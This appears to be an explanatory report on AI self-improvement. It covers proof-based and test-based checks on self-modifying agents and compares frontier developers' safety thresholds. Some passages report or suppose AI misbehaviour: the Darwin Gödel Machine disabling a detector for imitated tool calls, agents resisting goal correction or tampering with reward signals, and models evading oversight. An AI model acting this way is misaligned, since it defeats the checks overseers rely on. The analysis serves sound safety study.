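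Someone who expects bottlenecks to keep AI from accelerating its own progress has reason to set the threshold later, but also to say what would change their mind. If experiments are the main bottleneck, the warning sign would be AI that reliably predicts the results of large training runs from small ones. If human judgment about what to research is the main bottleneck, it would be AI that chooses research directions as well as senior researchers do. A company could include either sign in its policy alongside a threshold for the pace of progress, and the sign might appear before the pace changed.

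## Can a test guarantee safety through repeated self-modification?

If people hand AI research over to AI systems, the last check they make has to be good enough for every version that follows. Conitzer said that whether any check could be that good is a mathematical question, and researchers have worked on versions of it for more than 20 years. In principle a proof could cover all later versions, but nobody knows how to produce one for a modern AI system. A test that occasionally lets an unsafe change through gives less assurance with every change, though developers can limit how quickly that assurance declines.

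### Changing only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel machine, a program that starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher takes as given a set of axioms describing the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment and a utility function that scores possible futures. It generates rewrites of the code and looks for a proof that making one now would lead to a higher expected score than leaving the code alone. Once it finds a proof, the program makes the rewrite, which may replace the searcher.

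If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching and may find a better rewrite later. A successful proof therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting, a property that Schmidhuber calls global optimality. But the rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function. In an environment where the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. If the utility function left out something people care about, the machine could provably improve its score while making those people worse off.

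Some rewrites should be easy to justify. If the machine can double the speed of a subroutine, it only has to show that the change will save more time over the machine's lifetime than it takes to install. Other rewrites may be useful but impossible to prove useful. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and "this rewrite is useful" could be one of them. Rice's theorem also shows that, for any non-trivial question about what a program computes, no single method can give the right answer for every possible program. Programmers can still prove many facts about particular programs, and Schmidhuber argues that the theorem matters less than it seems to because a real machine faces a limited number of events in its lifetime.

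The practical difficulties are worse. Schmidhuber's searcher matches the fastest way of finding a proof up to a constant factor, but if the search uses a language of 10 instructions and the right proof-writing program is 20 instructions long, that factor can be as large as 1 followed by 20 zeros. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* describes ongoing work on "semantic self-verification", in which a system checks the meaning of what it does. Even simplified forms of this are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, though many individual cases could still be easy.

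The axioms may be the hardest part of a proof. Proving that a rewrite makes a coding agent better would require axioms about which bugs people will report and what repairs they would accept. Proving that it keeps the agent safe would require a formula for harm, and Young argues that any specification of such an ambiguous concept is bound to be incomplete. People change software based on tests all the time, without a guarantee, and the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score that way. This counts against Schmidhuber's suggestion that where a rewrite has no proof, people couldn't do much either.

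### Trusting an equally strong successor

Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove an action safe, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The machine can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what situations the successor will face. It needs a general argument that the successor will act only when it has proved an action safe, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

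The machine can't prove that everything the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. So the machine can prove "if the successor proves this action is safe, then it is safe" only if it could have proved the action safe itself. If it could prove that all of the successor's proofs have true conclusions, it could prove any statement, including false ones. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

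A machine can, however, approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. If we add to a set of axioms the statement that everything provable from it is true, the larger set justifies trust in the original set, but not in itself. A machine with ten such additions could start a line of ten successors, each with weaker axioms than its parent, but the last could not approve another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline in simplified settings, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities or have limited computing power, which includes any realistic AI system.

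The obstacle rules out one kind of proof, but it doesn't show that a successor is untrustworthy. It also doesn't prevent a machine from proving that new code will produce the same outputs as the old code, only faster. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time.

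When Yudkowsky announced the 2013 paper, one commenter objected that a self-improving AI system could just as well resemble the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts how it values positions. With so many possible models, the commenter argued, work on any one was unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky answered that research has to start somewhere, and that someone who couldn't explain how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power would have no hope of building a real chess computer. So far the commenter's doubt looks justified, since today's self-modifying agents don't act on proofs and aren't limited by Löb's theorem. Yudkowsky's reason for wanting proofs has held up better, because it concerns how errors accumulate in tests.

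### When an agent would keep its goals

Even a successor with perfect reasoning would be dangerous if it had the wrong goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would protect their goals from change, because a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent evaluates its options.

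Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. Suppose it earns an average of 0.6 per move while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops trying, and it values a reward 10 percent less for each move it has to wait. An endless series of equal rewards is then worth ten times a single one. The table uses these invented numbers to compare three kinds of agent.

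| Agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Behaviour it predicts | Value of keeping its goal | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whatever goal it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present self's | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Its altered self's | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug because its future self will be satisfied with anything. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the change would affect how it plays, so it is indifferent and might make the change by accident. The realistic agent predicts that it would stop trying to win after the change. It would expect 0.6 from the current move and very little afterwards, so it leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal realistic agent makes only changes that preserve its performance as measured by its original goal.

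The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change will do, which real agents don't. The coding agent that lost nearly half its refusals after storing notes from routine repairs was closer to an agent that doesn't know the effects of its changes. The proof also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with the chess program that sends the rewards, since tampering leaves the agent's utility function intact.

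Stable goals also have a drawback. If the designers made a mistake in the goal, a realistic agent would resist correction for the same reason that it ignores the bug. If they meant the goal to change as the agent learned what people value, it would have an incentive to stop learning. Goal preservation therefore improves safety only if the original goal was right. A developer that expects to find mistakes later needs a system that accepts correction, and Everitt and colleagues don't provide one.

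### How small errors add up

Suppose a test wrongly accepts 0.1 percent of unsafe changes, and its errors are independent. The chance that it accepts at least one of 1,000 unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the developer would have to stop after 51 unsafe proposals.

If a proof's axioms are true, everything that correctly follows from them is also true, however many proofs the system produces. A 1 percent chance that the axioms are wrong therefore remains 1 percent after 1,000 changes, whereas the risk that a test misses an error adds up with each change. This is why Yudkowsky thought tests were unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to how a system interprets its goals.

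A test could also keep the total risk low if it became stricter over time. Suppose the *n*th unsafe proposal has a 1/(100*n*²) chance of passing. These chances add up to about 1.6 percent, even if the proposals never stop. But the test would then have to accept no more than 1 in 10,000 unsafe changes by the tenth proposal and 1 in 100 million by the thousandth. To show with 95 percent confidence that a test meets the 1 in 100 million limit, a developer would have to try it on about 300 million unsafe examples without a mistake.

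### What strictness costs

A theory published as a preprint in March 2026 describes what happens to useful changes when a test becomes this strict, and *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) reports experiments on it. The theory concerns a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. It sets two conditions:

- **Bounded risk:** the chances of accepting an unsafe change, added up over all steps, have a finite total.
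- **Unbounded usefulness:** the chances of accepting a safe change, added up in the same way, have an infinite total.

The usefulness condition counts safe changes, whether or not they improve anything. A gate could meet it by accepting endless harmless edits to a code comment.

A gate can give each proposal a safety score and accept those above a cut-off. If the scores of safe and unsafe proposals overlap, a stricter cut-off also excludes more safe ones. For example, suppose the two sets of scores form bell curves of equal width whose averages are one standard deviation apart. The best possible gate that accepts 1 percent of unsafe proposals then accepts 9.2 percent of safe ones. Lowering the limit to one unsafe proposal in a million reduces the share of safe ones accepted to about 0.009 percent. On the 1/(100*n*²) schedule, the chances of accepting a safe change add up to only about 0.25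 over an endless series of proposals, so the gate would probably never accept one.

In general, if *δ* is the chance of accepting an unsafe change, the chance of accepting a safe one is at most *Cδ*^*β*, where *β* is below 1 and both *C* and *β* depend on how much the two kinds overlap. According to the preprint, this inequality and a related argument show that no such gate can meet both conditions if *δ* falls in proportion to 1/*n*^*p*, with *p* above 1. The preprint acknowledges that this result doesn't hold for every slower schedule. With the bell curves above, a gate whose error rate falls in proportion to 1/(*n*(log *n*)²) meets both conditions, although it accepts safe changes very rarely. Over a million proposals with error rates that add up to 1, the best gate would accept at most 87 safe changes.

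All 18 classifiers in *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* failed, including a neural network that classified all its training examples correctly. But in three physical systems where the experiments measured the overlap, safe and unsafe changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. At that distance, the best gate that accepts 1 percent of unsafe changes accepts only about 1.3 percent of safe ones, because it has almost no information to distinguish them. Failures under such conditions are weak evidence about how a gate with better information would perform.

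### A gate that measures distance

The theory's solution is to measure how far a change moves the system from a verified version. For example, if a robot arm's verified controller keeps it at least 10 centimetres from any obstacle, and changing the controller by one unit shifts the arm's path by at most 50 centimetres, then any change smaller than 0.2 units is safe. The gate accepts every change inside this "ball" around the verified controller and rejects the rest. To go further, the developer verifies a new controller near the ball's edge, measures its safety margin and draws a new ball around it. In one experiment, a chain of these balls let the language model Qwen2.5-7B move 234 times as far as a single ball would allow.

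The guarantee covers only the situations in which someone measured the margin. It may be possible to list these for a robot's workspace, but not for a conversation. The guarantee also depends on knowing the maximum effect of a change. The experiments used proven limits for systems with up to 17,408 parameters but only estimated them for language models. Estimates from randomly chosen changes can miss a rare change with a much larger effect. Under a formal limit, a model of Qwen's size could take only about two training steps inside each ball.

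The definitions of safety were also narrow. For GPT-2, an older language model, "safe" meant that a standard measure of its errors in predicting text stayed below twice its starting value, so a model could pass while becoming more willing to help with a crime. All 50 sampled changes inside the ball passed, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 percent, so the claim of zero errors depends on the estimated limit. For Qwen, the safety check consisted of ten prompts, and *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* describes it as a test of the mechanism, not of safety in real use.

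The theory is a preprint, and its contrast between classifiers and verifiers is open to question. The impossibility proof assumes that every region containing safe changes also contains unsafe ones. A ball containing only safe changes would violate that assumption, and a classifier that measured distance could then do as well as the verifier. The results are consistent only if the classifier receives a summary of each change while the verifier receives the change itself. On that reading, the verifier's advantage comes from better information about the system, which a classifier could also use.

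The preprint also contains a slip in its extension to proposals whose mix shifts over time, the case most like real self-modification. The sum of *δ*^*β* is finite when *p* is above 1/*β*, but it gives a different condition. Neither problem affects the bell-curve calculations above, but both are reasons not to base a safety policy on the general theorems yet.

### What carries over to real testing

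Developers revise their tests, look for evidence inside models, watch systems in use and withdraw versions that misbehave, rather than relying on proofs or a single fixed classifier. The theory concerns small adjustments to continuous numbers, but many of the changes agents make today are to notes, tools and code, where deleting one line can remove a permission check. A successor trained from scratch may also not be close to its predecessor in the sense the theory uses.

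The risk from repeated errors still accumulates when most proposals are safe, but more slowly. If only one proposal in 100 is unsafe, it takes about 100,000 proposals to reach the 63 percent chance of accepting an unsafe one. However, a test's errors are rarely independent. It may accept the same kind of unsafe change every time, and a system that keeps whatever scores well will tend to find such changes, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it disabled the detector for imitated tool calls. An error rate measured on randomly chosen unsafe changes can therefore be much too low.

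The theory counts every unsafe acceptance equally, but a developer can often undo one. If monitoring catches a bad change within a day and the developer restores the previous version, the harm may be small. Restoring it doesn't help if the change disables the monitoring or the agent does something irreversible in the meantime. A developer that relies on undoing changes therefore has to prevent the agent from tampering with the monitoring, and could also cap the number of changes between full tests.

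Young proposes safety limits that physical hardware enforces independently of the software. A machine with no network connection, for example, stays offline however often its program rewrites itself, as long as the program can't get someone to plug in a cable. Nobody has to verify such a limit again after each rewrite. The limit can restrict where a system acts, but it can't be used to check whether the training code the system writes for its successor is sound.

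## How have AI developers defined the threshold?

As AI systems take over more of a company's research, the company has to decide when its ordinary checks are no longer enough. Some developers set the threshold at a model that can do a researcher's job, some at a speedup in AI progress, and some at the point where the company no longer needs human researchers. Their promised responses differ even more. At the top level of its policy, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. Anthropic used to promise that it would stop if its safeguards weren't ready, but its current policy doesn't require a pause.

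### The wording now in force

The three most detailed definitions are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic gives two ways to meet its threshold, and either is enough.

| Developer and level | What counts as reaching it | What it measures | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|
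| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Whether AI matches a worker | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Whether people are still needed, or whether progress has sped up | Halt development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards |
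| Anthropic, first route | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Whether people are still needed | Planned security, monitoring and alignment work, with outside review of risk reports |
| Anthropic, second route | Two years of progress in one year, with automated research as a plausible major cause and further acceleration likely | Whether progress has sped up | The same as for the first route |
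| Google, acceleration | AI speeds up AI development substantially compared with historical rates | Whether progress has sped up | A safety case |
| Google, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Whether people are still needed | A safety case |

A company could meet one kind of definition without meeting the others. Suppose AI agents write all the code for a company's 1,000 researchers, but every experiment has to wait weeks for chips. The agents may well do the work of 1,000 engineers, which would meet OpenAI's High level, but progress might barely speed up. The company would also still need its researchers to choose the experiments.

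Progress could also double because a narrow system found a much cheaper way to train models, even if that system couldn't do an engineer's job. And a company could replace its whole research staff with AI without making faster progress, if the AI improved more slowly than new discoveries became harder to make. A developer that wants to cover all these cases needs more than one kind of definition.

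### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a single category for "model autonomy". The 2025 version split this into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and the ability to survive and replicate without human help. Only self-improvement became a tracked category. OpenAI said it split the category because self-improvement could cause a rapid acceleration that is hard to track and perhaps impossible to undo, and because measuring it requires different tests.

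The High level is meant to give OpenAI time to prepare for the Critical level. OpenAI says that by the time a model reaches High, the company will need to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security needed at Critical. But the only safeguard its framework lists for High self-improvement is better security. OpenAI doesn't specify how much of the other work must be finished, so a model could reach High while the company's preparations were well behind schedule, and OpenAI would still be following its rule.

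At the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. This requirement wouldn't apply to a model that reached High in self-improvement but not in cybersecurity, even though research agents may be able to edit their successors' training code. OpenAI partly covers this gap under long-range autonomy, where it lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a potential response for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category.

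The Critical level has two definitions because either one alone might not reveal the problem in time. OpenAI calls the superhuman research-scientist agent a leading indicator, since such an agent could exist before progress sped up. The fivefold pace is a lagging indicator because it appears only once progress has sped up. In OpenAI's example, an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3 would have to take about four weeks instead of about 20.

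The promise to halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, which the framework left to be defined later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 text, also points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

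OpenAI has applied the Critical level in cybersecurity, where the framework prescribes the same kind of halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller training runs and tests.

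On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* officially placed the model at the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had already slowed down before making this designation, which came with a plan for going ahead. This order makes sense if the safeguards work. It also suggests that a Critical designation for self-improvement might come with a list of safeguards and a date for resuming work, rather than a long halt.

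### What OpenAI has added since

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explained how the company meets its legal duties. It classes self-improvement under loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A model in the second of three tiers has about the same impact as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. A model in the third tier outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control.

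None of these tiers mentions the speed of research. A model that tripled OpenAI's pace but had no ability to evade oversight would fit them poorly. The document mostly concerns models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight, so it may not apply to the speed-up from a research model that never leaves the company. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach, including for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

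In its August post, OpenAI promised to "evolve" that framework to cover training as well as release. It doesn't appear to have published a rewritten version by early December, but it has changed its practice. Automated detectors now examine the internal activity of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tools. They pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more computing power. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

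In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described separate safety reviews for research, internal use and public release, which a model has to pass before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also decided to train its leading models without live access to the internet. These measures apply before a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement, so they fill some of the gap left by the High level. But a company can change an internal practice more quietly than a published threshold, and none of them specifies how fast research may go.

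OpenAI has also stated a broader principle without a test for it. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a September post in which the company wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. According to the post, any decision to proceed should depend on human control and informed democratic choices. The *Preparedness Framework*, by contrast, leaves the decision to OpenAI's own leaders and board.

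### Is a fivefold speed-up too late?

A critique from May 2026, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical level triggers too late, can't be measured, and leaves OpenAI to judge itself. Its main objection is to the fivefold speed-up. It estimates that if "several months" means six, about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before OpenAI had to act.

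On those assumptions, the correct figure is two and a half years, since six months at five times the normal pace equals 30 months of progress. OpenAI's example gives the same answer. At four weeks per generation, six months would produce 6.5 generations, which would have taken about 130 weeks at the 2024 pace. Three years of progress would take a little over seven months.

But the estimate assumes that the pace jumps straight from normal to five times normal. If it rose steadily over a year, that year alone would contain about three years of progress at the normal pace, before the six months at full speed began. So the critique's figure is slightly too high for the case it describes and probably too low for a gradual acceleration.

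The critique contrasts OpenAI's fivefold threshold with Anthropic's twofold one. Confirming each takes a similar amount of progress, because a full year at twice the normal pace also adds up to two years of progress. The more important difference is at speeds between the two. A company that ran at four times the 2024 pace for three years would make 12 years of progress without meeting OpenAI's fivefold test. It would reach the Critical level only if OpenAI decided that it had a superhuman research scientist.

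According to the critique, OpenAI doesn't define "generation" or "several months", or explain how to tell when two improvements are equivalent. The critique also cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research organisation, of how long better algorithms take to halve the computing power needed for a given result. The 95 percent range is 4.5 to 14.3 months, a roughly threefold difference.

That uncertainty is a bigger problem for a twofold threshold. Suppose a company's estimate of its baseline halving time could be wrong by a factor of 1.8 in either direction. An apparent fivefold speed-up would then be somewhere between 2.8 and 9 times, which is still a clear acceleration, but an apparent twofold speed-up could be as little as 1.1 times. The errors would cancel out if the company measured both periods with the same method and made the same proportional error in each. The missing definitions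 would still be a problem, because a company could change its answer by changing what it called a generation.

The argument about self-judgement is the strongest of the three. According to the critique, outside organisations helped test GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator. A halt would hurt OpenAI, so the company has an interest in reading an ambiguous threshold narrowly. A more precise threshold would reduce that problem, but someone would still have to check the company's data.

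The critique proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, and that an independent body do the evaluation. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Two months is the critique's estimate of how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading conference would accept. The critique acknowledges that the number is somewhat arbitrary.

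This would be easier to enforce than a phrase like "superhuman research-scientist agent". However, evaluators would need suitable tasks that take people two months, and a model's success on them wouldn't show that research was moving faster. It would work better as an early trigger alongside a measure of pace than as a replacement for one. OpenAI's framework is partly defensible because its High level is supposed to prompt preparation before any fivefold speed-up, though this defence would be more convincing if the High level required more than security controls.

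### Anthropic's earlier pair

Anthropic also started with a threshold based on matching a human worker. In March 2025, it split its existing AI research thresholds into two levels, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate effective scaling, a measure that combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

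Once a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it had identified and reduced the main risks from the model pursuing the wrong goals. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it wanted. It had already promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for each clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

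Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, and the new one no longer uses the entry-level researcher as a threshold. It keeps the duty that went with that threshold, although the timing of the change invites suspicion because Anthropic's models were getting close to the threshold. The new policy requires risk reports across all deployed models and has a separate threshold for AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use heavily themselves, because those systems could manipulate how the companies train and test their successors.

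The policy no longer includes a fixed early warning about research ability. It says that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. The ability of an entry-level researcher would have been a natural choice for one of these.

### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic's current threshold covers "automated R&D in key domains", which include energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because that domain probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess. Models meet the threshold by the first route if they could replace the entire research staff at a competitive cost. If Anthropic's researchers cost $1 billion a year, AI systems that did the same work for $5 billion would still count as competitive.

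The second route depends on three judgements. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress. Automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or computing power, must plausibly be a substantial cause. Progress must also look likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

The February version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers could also interpret as doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. In its example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a company would have to achieve in one year to double the rate of progress.

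This is a higher bar than "twice as fast" may suggest. If computing power still grew only threefold that year, better algorithms would have to supply the other factor of 27, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress. In this example, AI would have to triple the pace of software progress to double the pace of progress overall, and Forethought would already treat that tripling as very dangerous.

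The baseline also leaves room for judgement. Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without a significant contribution from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without one. A sustained period covers at least three generations of models, so one unusually good release can't set the baseline. But nobody outside Anthropic can observe what it would have expected. If it bought more chips and therefore expected faster progress, the baseline might rise too.

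The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before it has seen a year of doubled progress, whereas OpenAI's fivefold indicator doesn't allow this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic relied on expectation when it declared the threshold met in November 2026. A threshold that includes forecasts can give an earlier warning, but reasonable people with the same data may disagree about whether a company has crossed it.

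### What Anthropic promises to do

Anthropic lists two sets of measures for this threshold, one of which is its own plan. Under that plan, it will fund ambitious research into protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers. It aims to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It will test its models' alignment and try to break its own safeguards. It will also publish risk reports on this work, reviewed by at least one qualified and disinterested outsider.

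Much of this comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose aims the policy describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic had launched the security research projects by April 2026. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. The system was meant to match or beat the combined efforts of the people Anthropic pays to find such weaknesses, but only for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. This is useful evidence that Anthropic can meet its goals, but testing safeguards against weapons misuse does little to check whether an AI system is training its successor properly.

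The other set, recommendations for the whole industry, is much more demanding. A developer would have to argue convincingly that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal its models to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It would need similar protection against its own employees, including the chief executive. It would also have to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, while allowing for the possibility that the models had tampered with the evidence. Anthropic uses these recommendations to guide its work but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

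Anthropic's threshold depends less on the company's own judgement than OpenAI's does, because it involves outside review. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, the power to request external reviews and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. But a critical review doesn't by itself oblige the company to stop. The reviewer's influence depends on whether published criticism embarrasses Anthropic enough to change what it does.

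### The dropped promise and the competitors

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. If it couldn't do that in time, it would have to pause. Anthropic said it dropped this promise because the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

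Critics consider this a serious retreat. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin listed it among actions he thought conflicted with Anthropic's stated concern for safety. Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral promises to slow down or stop when it couldn't show that the risk was under control. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this adds little protection because any company can do the same.

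Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its rivals would continue and staying near the front lets it make the industry safer. But every company that thinks itself more careful than the others can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop first. The old promise was valuable partly because it didn't depend on Anthropic's opinion of its competitors.

The new policy replaces the earlier commitment with a conditional one. Anthropic commits to following its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. In Conitzer's shared-risk game, a promise like this could be enough if each side could check on the other. It doesn't help while even one important competitor refuses.

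OpenAI's framework also takes rivals into account, but in the opposite direction. When OpenAI announced the 2025 version, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework allows this only if OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, judges that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remains more protective than the other developer. How far OpenAI can lower its safeguards therefore still depends partly on the other developer's.

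The requirement to avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk is also weaker than it sounds, because if a dangerous system is already on the market, a second one with slightly better safeguards may add little risk. That reasoning may sometimes be sound for biological weapons, since an attacker needs only one model. It makes less sense for self-improvement, because a second company with a fully automated research department could speed up the race even if the first already had one.

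Anthropic recently took a step on its own that doesn't depend on either route. The Straits Times article *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that, as of November 30, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days but said that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor. Older models can presumably continue the research in the meantime, so Anthropic gives up only the new model's advantage over them. This makes the wait easy to adopt but also limits how much it can slow progress.

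UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company was considering updating its policy to keep people in control of that work. Such a rule would be easier to obey than one about how fast progress may go, because it would limit what Anthropic may do with a model.

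### Google and the other developers

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of Google's framework in September, and Google updated it the following April. The framework's acceleration level is broader than OpenAI's and Anthropic's because it doesn't specify a multiple. "Substantially" faster than historical rates could mean 50 percent faster or five times as fast. This lets Google act early, but it also makes it hard for anyone else to show that Google should have acted.

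The automation level is ambiguous in a different way, because AI that can do the work of "any" team could mean AI that can replace one team or every team. If it means every team, the level is close to Anthropic's first route, though Google requires a comparable cost and Anthropic allows up to five times as much. If it means one team, Google could reach the level much sooner, for instance with a system that replaced only the group that makes training code run faster.

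Google requires a safety case at either level. This requirement is more specific than OpenAI's response at its High level and less drastic than the halt at its Critical level. Google separately assesses a model's ability to evade oversight.

Amazon sets its threshold for automated research at AI that replaces human researchers and fully automates the development of frontier models. Microsoft includes AI research in a wider category for advanced autonomy, much as OpenAI did in 2023. Meta and xAI had no threshold for AI research when METR compared the frameworks in December 2025.

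### What the definitions leave out

The main definitions apply poorly to a system that keeps learning after release. OpenAI measures its tracked capabilities at each deployment its framework covers, and Anthropic's risk reports describe its models as of publication. Suppose a developer tests an agent in January and finds it well below the threshold. By June the agent has saved thousands of research methods from its work for customers and become much better at designing experiments. If the developer hasn't released a new version, it may have no scheduled reason to test the agent again.

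OpenAI's governance framework allows for assessments after release, and it treats the result of a single test as a lower limit on what a model can do. Anthropic's second route would also count the agent if its learning helped to double the pace of progress. But neither company says how much an agent may change before its old test results no longer apply. A developer could set such a limit without a new theory of self-improvement, for example by repeating its research tests after a fixed number of saved skills or weight updates.

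Several of the definitions also focus on the developer's own staff. OpenAI's High level compares a model with an assistant for each OpenAI researcher, and Anthropic's first route concerns Anthropic's own staff. A company with abundant computing power and excellent engineers might gain little from a model that would let a weaker rival catch up in months. If it sold that model, it could stay below its own threshold while its customers' research sped up. Anthropic's second route might cover this case because it refers to progress in AI capabilities without specifying whose, but Anthropic would need to know what its customers were doing.

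All the definitions of pace are also limited because they measure how fast AI improves but not whether oversight is keeping up. A company might be able to manage twice the normal pace if its monitoring improved just as quickly, but even the normal pace might be too fast if its monitoring had stalled. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits that would take oversight into account. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that developers would agree not to go past a certain level of capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

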